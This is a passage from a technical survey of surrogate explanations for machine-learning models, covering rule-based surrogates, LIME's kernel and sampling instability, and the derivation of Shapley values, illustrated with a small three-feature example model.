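# Surrogate explanations of machine-learning models: additive feature attribution, rule-based surrogates and the limits of global explanation

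## What is a surrogate explanation?

A surrogate explanation uses a simpler model to explain a complex machine-learning model. Someone builds the simpler model so that its outputs come close to those of the complex one, then interprets it in place of the complex one. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) describes a surrogate as "a model of a model".

Surrogate explanations are needed because many of the models that predict best are hard to interpret. A random forest combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, and a deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Someone with access to either model can inspect every step and still learn very little about why one loan application got a low score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) observes that the best explanation of a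 simple model is the model itself. Because a complex model is too hard to understand to serve as its own explanation, the paper uses a separate "explanation model", which it defines as any interpretable approximation of the original.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, say that it is better to use a simple model from the start wherever one works, but that in many situations a more complex model predicts better. Often the complex model is also already in use, and the person who has to make sense of it had no say in building it.

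The *primary model* is the model to be explained, a function f from inputs to an output. Papers in this field also call it the black box, the oracle or the teacher, but "primary model" is more neutral. The *surrogate model*, g, is a simpler model that imitates f and that people read in its place. *Fidelity* is how closely the outputs of g match those of f on a stated set of inputs. A *global explanation* describes the primary model's behaviour over all the inputs it may receive, and a *local explanation* explains one prediction and is valid at or near one input.

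*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes global surrogates, which must match f on the whole training set, from local ones, which must match it only in a neighbourhood of a single input. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) argues that narrowing the region can raise fidelity without making g more complicated. For example, a straight line can closely follow a short stretch of a winding curve but not the whole curve. However, a g fitted to a narrow region provides no reliable information about inputs outside it.

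Engineers use "surrogate model" in a different sense, to mean a fast emulator that replaces a slow simulation, such as one of airflow over a wing, to save computing time. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two senses and note that an emulator is often as opaque as the simulator it replaces. A surrogate explanation, by contrast, must be readable to serve its purpose.

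### Three kinds of model that people can read

The usual candidates for g are linear models, decision trees and sets of rules, and a reader gets something different from each.

Suppose a hospital uses a linear model to predict the length of a stay as 2 days, plus 3 if the patient has surgery, plus 1 if the patient is over 70. The reader learns from the coefficients that surgery adds three days for every patient, old or young. This uniform effect is a strong claim about the world, and it comes from the form of the model whether or not the data support it.

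A decision tree is a branching series of questions. The first question in this tree is whether the patient has had surgery. If not, the tree predicts 2 days. If so, the next question is whether the patient is over 70, and the tree predicts 9 days for patients who are and 5 days for those who aren't. To explain one prediction, the reader follows the path from the top question to a *leaf*, where the questions end and the tree gives its answer. Age affects the prediction only for patients who have had surgery, which the linear model could not represent.

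A decision set is a collection of if-then rules, each of which can be read on its own. *Interpretable Decision Sets*, by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, gives an example learned from medical records. One rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness; another predicts depression for patients who are at risk of it and have had it before. In a decision list, "else" joins the rules, so understanding one rule requires reading those above it. In the paper's decision list, learned from the same data, the third rule predicts diabetes from body mass and age, but only for patients whom the first two rules don't cover.

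Because the rules in a decision set are independent, some patients fit no rule, and others fit two rules that disagree. A decision set therefore needs a default label for the uncovered cases and a way of breaking ties. Across the data sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues, one or the other was used between 14% and 22% of the time. In those cases the rules alone do not determine the prediction. For this reason, a rule's *coverage*, the share of inputs to which it applies, matters as much as whether the rule is right.

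None of these forms is readable at every size. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) remarks that nobody could call a decision tree with a hundred levels interpretable. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) notes that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a linear model's prediction, a person can look up any single weight and still not understand the prediction. So a method for building surrogates has to control the size of g as well as its type.

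### A model small enough to check

It helps to have a primary model whose workings are in plain view. Let a, b and c be three features, each either 0 or 1, and let

f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab.

The feature c does not appear in the formula, so changing it never changes the output. That leaves four cases, each of which covers two inputs, one with c = 0 and one with c = 1:

| a | b | f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
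| 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 22 |

Switching a from 0 to 1 adds 4 to the output when b is 0 and 10 when b is 1. The difference comes from the term 6ab, which is an *interaction*, a part of the output that depends on a and b jointly and can't be written as the sum of one term for a and one term for b. This model is too small to need a surrogate, but readers can check a proposed explanation against the table to see what it gets right.

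### The general recipe

Most methods for building surrogates are versions of one optimisation problem. Choose a class G of readable models, and within it find the g that minimises

disagreement(f, g) + λ · complexity(g).

The first term measures how far the outputs of g are from those of f on chosen inputs. The second grows with the size of g, and λ sets how much fidelity to give up for a simpler model. Vidal and Ferry write the problem in this general form. LIME, which explains single predictions, solves a local version of it.

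In practice, g is often fitted much like an ordinary machine-learning model, except that one runs f on a collection of inputs and trains g on the outputs as if they were the correct answers.

If all eight inputs of the small model count equally and disagreement is the average squared difference, the best sum of separate terms is g = 8.5 + 7a + 5b. Its outputs, in the order of the table, are 8.5, 15.5, 13.5 and 20.5. Each is off by 1.5, so the disagreement is 2.25. The best model that uses a alone is g = 11 + 7a, with a disagreement of 8.5. If the complexity of g is the number of features it uses, disagreement plus λ times complexity is 2.25 + 2λ for the longer model and 8.5 + λ for the shorter one. The shorter model is therefore better when λ exceeds 6.25. The explanation then omits b, although f depends on b exactly as much as before.

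The choice of penalty therefore affects what the reader sees, as do three choices that the recipe leaves implicit: the class of g, the inputs on which agreement is measured, and the features g uses.

First, the surrogate's class affects how accurately and compactly it can reproduce the primary model. A decision tree that splits on a and then on b has four leaves, one for each row of the table, and reproduces f exactly, which no linear model in a and b can do. If the primary model were a plain sum of twenty features, a linear surrogate would have the advantage, because a tree would need an enormous number of leaves to imitate what a linear model expresses in twenty numbers.

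The choice of inputs is less visible but can change the explanation just as much. For inputs with b = 0, the best linear surrogate is 10 + 4a, and for inputs with b = 1 it is 12 + 10a. Both are exact. Over all inputs, the coefficient of a was 7. So 4, 10 and 7 are each a correct answer to what a contributes, depending on the inputs used. But 7 is an average of the other two, and switching a never changes the output by 7 at any input. This is common in global explanations, which describe a model's average behaviour, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Global Model-Agnostic Methods*. For local surrogates, *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) argues that the choice of neighbourhood controls what the explanation means, and so deserves more care than fitting g, which is routine.

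The surrogate g need not use the same features as f. A text classifier may work on long lists of numbers that encode each word, while its surrogate uses only the presence or absence of words, because a person can follow that. The choice of features limits what g can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". A surrogate whose features are patches of the image, each present or absent, cannot express that rule, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Richer features can also make an explanation shorter. If g for the small model may use the feature "a and b are both 1", then 12 + 10ab, with a single term, has a disagreement of 2, slightly lower than the 2.25 of the best model with separate terms for a and b.

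Readers usually see an explanation as a bar chart or a few rules, with no record of these decisions. *bLIMEy* (2019) splits the explanation of a single prediction into three modules (the features, the sampling of inputs, and the fitting of the readable model), so that users have to make each choice deliberately. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, ask researchers to report the neighbourhood, the family of surrogates, the strength of the penalty, the quality of the fit, and how much the explanation changes with the random seed. Readers seem to need at least this much, since a statement such as "a contributes 7" has no definite meaning unless the set of inputs is specified.

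### What a surrogate imitates, and what it leaves open

A surrogate is trained to imitate the primary model's output. *Explainable Predictive Modeling for Limited Spectral Data* (2022) notes that the primary model's success at predicting real outcomes plays no part in training a global surrogate. Suppose the true outcome for a = 1 and b = 1 is 16, and f gives 22. A surrogate that also gives 22 has perfect fidelity there but is wrong by 6. This helps somebody looking for the faults of f, since a surrogate that corrected the error would conceal it, but it can mislead somebody who wants to learn about the world.

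In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, an early paper on the subject, Craven and Shavlik distinguished accuracy from fidelity. They used a method called Trepan to build decision trees that imitate neural networks. They defined accuracy as the share of test examples that a tree classifies correctly, and fidelity as the share on which the tree and the network agree. On a data set about promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the tree's accuracy was 87.6% and its fidelity only 85.7%. On heart-disease data, fidelity was higher than accuracy, at 94.1% compared with 81.8%. Later work does not always keep this distinction, and *Understanding surrogate explanations* uses both terms to mean agreement with the primary model.

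Matching outputs is also different from describing how the primary model arrives at them. Suppose that c always equals a in the available data. Then g = 10 + 4c + 2b + 6bc agrees with f on every recorded example, but it uses c, which does not appear in f, in place of a. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, warn that a surrogate may reproduce a random forest's predictions closely while relying on different variables, and so mislead anyone who reads it as an account of how the forest makes its predictions. Their comparison of 12 methods supports this warning. When the task was to predict a number, SLIM, a tree with a small additive model in each leaf, performed best overall at matching the forests' predictions, while node harvest and SIRUS stood out for their similarity to the forests' structure.

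More data would expose the mistake about c once it included an example in which a and c differed. But some differences would not show up in any amount of data. One program might compute f by multiplying and adding, and another might store the four numbers of the table and look them up. Their outputs agree on every possible input, so a surrogate fitted only to outputs will be the same for both. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that such explanations can support a weak understanding of the primary model, a grasp of connections that may be merely logical or probabilistic, but not an explanatory understanding of it. How much that matters depends on the question. A bank customer who wants to know whether a higher income would change the decision needs only the connection between inputs and outputs, whereas an engineer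 who wants to know whether the model multiplies or looks up values will have to examine its internal workings.

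## How does a linear surrogate explain one prediction?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model to the primary model's outputs on altered copies of one input. It is model-agnostic because it uses only the primary model's inputs and outputs, so it works the same way for a random forest as for a neural network. Ribeiro and colleagues published it in 2016, and many later methods change one or more of its steps.

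### The steps of LIME

The first step is to describe the input as a list of features that can each be on or off. In a text, the features are its words. In an image, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which a separate algorithm finds. For a column of numbers in a table, the software divides the column's range into bins, and the feature is on for any value in the same bin as the value being explained, for example "income is between 30,000 and 45,000". The *simplified input* is the list of ones and zeros that records which features are on. For the input being explained, every entry is one.

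LIME then makes altered copies of the input, called samples, by switching features off at random. In a text, it deletes the switched-off words. In an image, it turns the patches grey, and in a table, it replaces the original value with one from another bin. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, treat all of these as ways of simulating a missing feature. LIME runs the primary model on every sample and fits a regression to the outputs. For a classifier, the output is the probability of one class, so each class needs its own explanation.

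Samples close to the explained input should count for more, so each sample z gets a weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D(x, z) is the distance between z and the explained input x. The *kernel width*, σ, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The surrogate is the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the samples and z′ is the simplified form of z. The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, so K is the length of the explanation. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose them with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of the chosen features by ordinary least squares.

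Those coefficients are the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that the prediction relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The accuracy figure did not reveal this reliance. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

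The paper also tested LIME on primary models simple enough that the right answer was known. These were logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one book or DVD review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME finds the features a model uses, at least when there are few of them and LIME draws 15,000 samples, but it is less informative about whether the coefficients have the right size.

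### The small model at a = b = c = 1

The small model f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab gives 22 when all three features are 1. Let "off" mean 0. Switching off a alone lowers the output to 12, switching off b alone lowers it to 14, and switching off c alone leaves it at 22. If nearly all the weight lies on these three samples and the explained input, the surrogate only has to match the drops of 10, 8 and 0, and it is

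g = 4 + 10a + 8b + 0c.

If all eight inputs have equal weight, the best linear fit is the one from the previous section, 8.5 + 7a + 5b, which gives 20.5 at the explained input.

Other kernel widths give results between these two. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, consider samples in which each feature is on or off with equal probability, and measure distance by the number of features that are off. They prove that weighting such samples with the kernel is equivalent to drawing unweighted samples in which each feature stays on with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). For the small model, with no penalty, the best surrogate is then

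g = (10 − 6p²) + (4 + 6p)a + (2 + 6p)b.

| Kernel width σ | p | Constant | a | b | c | g at the explained input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | almost 1 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 22.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 0 | 22.0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 0 | 21.6 |
| very large | 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 20.5 |

Every row is a correct fit, but the rows suit different questions. Someone who wants to know what would have changed her own result needs the 10 in the first row, which is the drop from switching off a alone. The 7 in the last row is more useful for judging how much a matters when other features may be missing too. It is an average that includes settings quite unlike the input being explained.

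With every feature off, the narrow surrogate predicts 4, whereas the primary model predicts 10. The interaction between a and b adds 6 and disappears if either feature is turned off, so the narrow surrogate attributes the full 6 to each and subtracts it twice when both are off. The wide surrogate splits the 6 between them but does not reproduce the prediction being explained. The kernel width only determines where the error falls. Shapley weighting, the subject of the next section, distributes it differently again.

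The limit K can remove more information from the explanation than the kernel does. With K = 1 and a narrow kernel, the surrogate is 12 + 10a, which leaves out the drop of 8 from switching off b.

### What the coefficients converge to

With enough samples, the randomness averages out and LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated those values for a simplified version of LIME for tabular data, applied to a linear primary model. A linear model is a fair test because a method that distorts it is unlikely to do better on a neural network.

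They showed that each coefficient is proportional to the primary model's slope in that feature, and that features the model does not use get a coefficient of zero. However, the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and a kernel width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, so one of two equally strong features looked almost three times as important as the other. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero but that of x₁ was not. They also proved that the surrogate's error at the explained input is generally not zero, as with the 20.5 above.

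Garreau and von Luxburg's second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses a method much closer to the public software. By default, the software divides each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data, and uses a kernel width of √(0.75d) for d features. To make a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then a value within that bin. When the kernel is wide, the paper's formula for a coefficient reduces to the model's average output when the feature's value is in the same bin as the explained input's, minus its average output when the value is in any other bin.

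Here the kernel width can no longer give a zero coefficient to a feature that a linear model uses. The paper attributes the earlier result to a simplification, which gave every bin the same mean and spread for sampling. But the choice of bins can also produce a zero coefficient. Take a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10, let the primary model add 3 to its output for each unit of the feature, and explain an input where the feature is 1. With four bins, the value lies in the bin from 0 to 5, whose midpoint is 2.5. The midpoints of the other three bins average −0.83. The difference is 3.33, which multiplied by 3 gives a coefficient of 10. With five bins, the value lies in the central bin, whose midpoint is 0, and the midpoints of the others also average 0. The coefficient is therefore 0, although the model has not changed. In the paper's experiment on a linear model with ten features,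 going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

Binning also gives two inputs that share all their bins the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. In the example with four bins, inputs with feature values of 0.1 and 4.9 both get a coefficient of 10, though the model's outputs for them differ by 14.4. An input at −0.1 gets −10. Someone comparing the explanations of two similar customers might mistake this jump, which is caused by the edge of a bin, for a change in the model's behaviour.

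The kernel width remains a problem for non-linear models. On a model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found a coefficient that changed sign as the width grew. A very small width drives all the coefficients to zero, so they advise a large one and consider the default satisfactory. But a large width makes the explanation less local. If each feature of the small model is off in half the samples, the default width for three features gives coefficients of 7.3 and 5.3, much closer to the equal-weight answer than to 10 and 8. With four bins per column, a sample falls in the same bin as the explained input only a quarter of the time in any given column. By default, then, LIME for tables describes something closer to average behaviour than most users probably assume.

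The kernel's measure of distance is also crude, because it depends only on how many features have changed bins, not on how far they have moved. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on a function with a single bump and explained its predictions for inputs where the function is flat. Even far from the bump, the first feature got a large coefficient if the input was in line with the bump along that feature. Garreau and von Luxburg expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, because chance alignments are rarer.

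Theoretical results for other kinds of data are more favorable to LIME, though they cover simple cases. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the limiting coefficients for text and finds them sensible for linear models and simple decision trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that when the primary model is smooth, a patch's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which average the model's slope along a path from a reference image to the real one. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that a version of LIME that uses continuous noise instead of on/off features has the same expected result as SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slope over noisy copies of the input.

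### Why two runs can disagree

Because the number of samples is limited, two runs on the same input can produce different explanations. Later measurements do not support the claim by Ribeiro and colleagues that the method is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because the kernel weights the samples.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest of 500 trees on breast-cancer data and explained the same case 100 times, with 1,000 samples per run and a limit of five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 photographs and compared the 20 most important patches from each run. At the default kernel width for images, 0.25, the patches shared by two runs made up only about 40% of those that appeared in either, even with more than 2,000 samples, which means that two runs agreed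 on about 11 of their 20 patches.

Tan and colleagues attribute the problem to the weights. Suppose LIME explains the small model using 1,000 samples, a width of 0.25 and ridge regression, the software's usual choice, which adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the objective. About 125 samples have only a switched off, and each has a weight of e^(−16), roughly one ten-millionth. A surrogate that always predicts 22 is wrong by 10 on each of these samples, yet together they add only about 0.001 to the objective. Setting the coefficient of a to its correct value of 10 would remove that error but add 100 to the penalty. The best surrogate is therefore almost exactly the constant 22, with coefficients near zero, and their order depends on random variation in the sampling. It would take about 70 million samples for the coefficient of a to reach half its correct value.

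The Lasso adds to the instability. Zhou and colleagues point out that it tends to select irrelevant features early, and when two features are nearly tied, chance variation in a few samples determines which one the user sees.

More samples would reduce the disagreement between runs, but each sample requires a query to the primary model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, but needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that querying the primary model less often saves time but makes the disagreement worse.

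### Repairs

Zhou and colleagues use a statistical test to choose the number of samples. Each time the Lasso is about to add a feature, the test checks whether the gap between the best and second-best candidates is large enough that a fresh set of samples would give the same choice. If not, the method estimates how many samples would be enough, draws them and starts again. The number of samples needs an upper limit, because two equally important features would keep the method sampling indefinitely.

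Tan and colleagues draw samples near the explained input and weight them all equally, so the penalty no longer outweighs the data. At the default width, their versions gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. One version keeps LIME's on/off features and converges to the same explanation as LIME. But by the paper's formula, a feature at that width would be switched off only about once in nine million draws, so this version's explanations may be stable merely because the samples hardly differ between runs. Another version avoids this problem by adding random noise to the input itself.

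A third approach avoids random sampling, so every run gives the same result. It divides the training data into clusters and fits the linear model to the real examples in the cluster containing the input being explained. *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the fit may be poor where training examples are scarce. A comparison by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, supports this. The clustering method scored a perfect 1.000 for stability on all eight of their data sets, but its fidelity (R²) on California house prices was 0.26, meaning that the surrogate reproduced only 26% of the variation in the primary model's outputs.

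How stable LIME appears also depends on the measure. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two indices. As *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes them, one measures whether repeated runs select the same features, and the other measures whether a selected feature keeps the same coefficient. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between two lists of coefficients, and ordinary linear LIME scores at least 0.98 on every data set. Large coefficients dominate this score. If one run gives four features the coefficients 10, 8, 0.1 and 0, and another gives 10, 8, 0 and 0.1, their similarity is above 0.999, yet the runs disagree about the third most important feature. Cosine similarity is therefore a reasonable guide to the stability of the largest coefficients, but a poor one for readers who rely on the whole list.

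### Local surrogates that are not linear

All of these repairs keep the linear surrogate, so none of them can represent an interaction like the 6ab in the small model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tried changing the surrogate instead. They fitted a decision tree to the weighted samples and rewrote it as a small neural network, a "neural decision tree", in which each yes-or-no question becomes a gradual transition. They then adjusted the thresholds and leaf values together to match the primary model more closely. The primary model was a neural network with four hidden layers. The fidelity of each surrogate was as follows:

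| Data set | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural tree did best on seven of the eight datasets. The linear surrogate did clearly better on Ames Housing, which suggests that the network was close to a plain sum around the inputs being explained. Better sampling can also matter as much as a more flexible surrogate. In the same paper, the linear method of Tan and colleagues reached 0.91 on Ames Housing and 0.83 on Breast Cancer, ahead of the neural tree on both.

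In a further experiment, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos added hidden layers to the primary model to make it more complex. The linear surrogates lost fidelity fastest, and their scores often fell below 0.2 with three or more hidden layers. The fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or declined after two or three layers, while neural trees stayed much more faithful. Depth alone doesn't determine how nonlinear a network is near a given input, and the linear surrogates in the table score between 0.24 and 0.89 against a network with four hidden layers, so the direction of the result is more convincing than the exact figures.

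The neural tree's extra fidelity comes with lower stability, which on Digits fell from 0.98 for the linear surrogate to 0.82 for the neural tree. The neural tree may also be harder to read, because its gradual transitions can let several leaves contribute to a single prediction, whereas an input to an ordinary tree follows one path. The authors say that the neural tree remains interpretable, but they did not test this with readers. To compare the surrogates' stability, they reduced each explanation to one importance score per feature. Users who see only those scores cannot see the interactions that the tree was meant to capture.

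## Why do Shapley values give a unique additive explanation?

In the small model, LIME's coefficient for a was 10 with a narrow kernel and 7 with a very wide one, and LIME provides no basis for preferring either. Lundberg and Lee instead listed properties that an explanation should have and looked for the numbers that satisfy all of them. Only the Shapley values do. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the output with every feature absent.

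### The additive form

An *additive feature attribution* explains one prediction with a function of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ,

where the sum runs over the M features of the simplified input, z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is the amount attributed to feature i.

Lundberg and Lee found that six existing methods have this form. LIME has it because its surrogate is linear in on/off features. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, compares the explained input with a reference input and divides the difference in output among the features by passing it back through the layers. The shares add up to the whole difference, so φ₀ is the output for the reference. Layer-wise relevance propagation, another method for neural networks, is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activation of every neuron set to zero. The remaining three methods use Shapley values.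 One retrains the model on every subset of the features, and the other two avoid retraining by sampling replacement values for the absent features.

These methods can still give different numbers for the same prediction. Comparing them requires a *value function* v(S), which is the primary model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The next section discusses how to choose one. Here an absent feature takes the value 0, so we can read v from the small model's table of outputs. For example, v({a}) is 14.

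### Three properties

*Local accuracy* requires the attributions and φ₀ to add up to the prediction, with φ₀ equal to the output when every feature is absent. The common method of scoring each feature by removing it on its own violates this. In the small model, a scores 10 and b scores 8, which total 18, but the prediction is 12 above the output with no features. LIME with a very wide kernel also violates local accuracy, because its surrogate gives 20.5 instead of 22.

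*Missingness* requires a feature absent from the explained input to get an attribution of zero. An explanation of a film review would violate it by giving the word "excellent" a score of 3 when the review doesn't contain that word. Local accuracy would not rule this out, because the formula multiplies an absent word's score by zero. All six methods satisfy missingness.

*Consistency* requires that if a feature adds at least as much to the output in a second model as in a first, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not be lower in the second. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that a standard method for tree models violates this. Suppose one tree outputs 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. A second tree does the same but adds 10 for any patient with a cough, so cough matters more in the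 second tree. The standard method follows a patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output when that feature is tested. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common and the first tree tests for fever first, the average for a patient with both symptoms goes from 20 to 40 to 80, and cough gets 40. If the second tree tests for cough first, the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90, and cough gets only 25. The Shapley value for cough, based on the same averages, rises from 30 in the first tree to 35 in the second.

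### Averaging over orders

To calculate Shapley values, we start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time, and record how much each one changes the output. We then average each feature's changes over all possible orders. For three features, a, b and c, there are six orders, and a comes before b in half of them.

| Order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a before b | 4 | 8 | 0 |
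| b before a | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The attributions add up to 12, which is 22 − 10. In general,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For a, the sets are the empty set, {c}, {b} and {b, c}. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and a adds 4, 4, 10 and 10, which again gives 7.

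### Why no other numbers will do

Lundberg and Lee's theorem is not quite right as stated. It holds that, once the value function is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three properties. Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), gives as a counterexample a method that always removes the features in the same order. Removing a and then b from the small model gives 10 to a and 2 to b. These add up to 12, and an absent feature gets nothing. Consistency also holds, because each score is one of the feature's own contributions, so it can't fall if all of those contributions stay the same or rise.

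The missing condition is *symmetry*, which requires that two features get the same attribution if they always make the same contribution. Lundberg and Lee left it out because they believed consistency implied it. Van Batenburg also found an error in the weights of their printed formula, which in one example produces attributions that sum to 1 when they should sum to 2. The theorem follows from a result about games that H. Peyton Young proved in 1985, once symmetry is added, the formula is corrected, and symmetry and consistency are applied only to features present in the explained input.

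The small model shows how the properties determine the attributions. If a feature makes exactly the same contributions in two models, consistency requires its attribution to be the same in both, because neither can be lower than the other. In the small model, a adds 4 without b and 10 with b, as it does in the model 10 + 4a + 4b + 6ab. In this second model, a and b are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal attributions. The feature c gets zero because it contributes nothing, just as in a model with a constant output, where all three features would share a total of zero equally. The attributions must add up to 14, so a gets 7 in the second model and therefore 7 in the small model. The same argument with 10 + 2a + 2b + 6ab shows that b gets 5 in the small model.

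The proof doesn't establish that these properties are the right ones to want. As evidence for them, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide credit in simple stories. In one, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earned $5 because only the best score counted. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and $0. People's answers were much closer to Shapley values than to LIME or DeepLIFT. But the two stories had only 30 and 52 respondents and two or three inputs each, so the results are weak evidence that people would find the same division natural for a model with a hundred features.

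### What the equal split hides

The Shapley value of a is its own term plus half the joint term, 4 + 3 = 7, and the value of b is 2 + 3 = 5. Any value function can be written this way as a sum of terms, one for each group of features, where each term counts only when the whole group is present. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that Shapley's original conditions require each group's term to be split equally among its members.

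The joint term is no longer visible after the split. The attributions are also 7, 5 and 0 for the model 10 + 7a + 5b, which has no interaction, and for 10 + a − b + 12ab, which has twice the interaction of the original. In the latter, b on its own lowers the output. Someone who sees only the attributions cannot tell which of the three models produced them.

The interaction reappears as error when some features are absent. The Shapley surrogate, 10 + 7a + 5b, puts that error in a different place from LIME:

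| a | b | f | Shapley | LIME, narrow kernel | LIME, very wide kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 17 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 20.5 |

Local accuracy makes the Shapley surrogate exact when all features are present and when none are, but it is 3 too high in between. The 7 for a is therefore still an average and does not predict what happens when a changes. The coefficients 7 and 5 match those of the very wide kernel only because the small model has no interaction among three features.

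### Shapley values by regression

A regression like LIME's also produces Shapley values if it uses different weights. Lundberg and Lee's version, KernelSHAP, drops the penalty on complexity and forces g to match v exactly when all features are absent and when all are present. It gives every other set of s features the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size.

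These weights can be derived by comparing two features, i and k. Let T be any set of features that contains neither, and suppose that the regression weight w depends only on the size of a set. Setting the derivatives of the weighted squared error to zero makes φᵢ − φₖ a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {k}), where each T has weight w(|T| + 1). Subtracting the Shapley formula for k from the one for i gives an average of the same differences, with weights proportional to |T|! (M − |T| − 2)!. The two averages are equal if w(s) is proportional to (s − 1)! (M − s − 1)!, which is π(s) up to a constant factor. The regression attributions and the Shapley values then have the same pairwise differences and the same total, so they are identical.

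For three features, π is 1/3 for sets of one or two features, so all six sets count equally. In the small model, the difference between the attributions of a and b is the average of 14 − 12 (without c) and 14 − 12 (with c), which is 2. The difference between a and c is the average of 14 − 10 (without b) and 22 − 12 (with b), which is 7. The only attributions that have these differences and add up to 12 are 7 for a, 5 for b and 0 for c.

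With more features, the weights are far from equal. With 15 features, a set containing one or fourteen of them has 1,716 times the weight of a set containing seven. The Shapley kernel gives samples with almost every feature absent as much weight as samples with almost every feature present, whereas LIME's kernel favours the latter.

### The cost of an exact answer

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating v on all 2^M subsets of the M features. If each evaluation takes a millisecond, the calculation takes about 17 minutes for 20 features, 12 days for 30, and 37 million years for 60.

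The simplest alternative is to average over a random sample of orders. The estimate is correct on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) point out in *PolySHAP* that direct sampling methods like this one use each model evaluation for at most two features' attributions, whereas KernelSHAP's regression uses each one for all of them.

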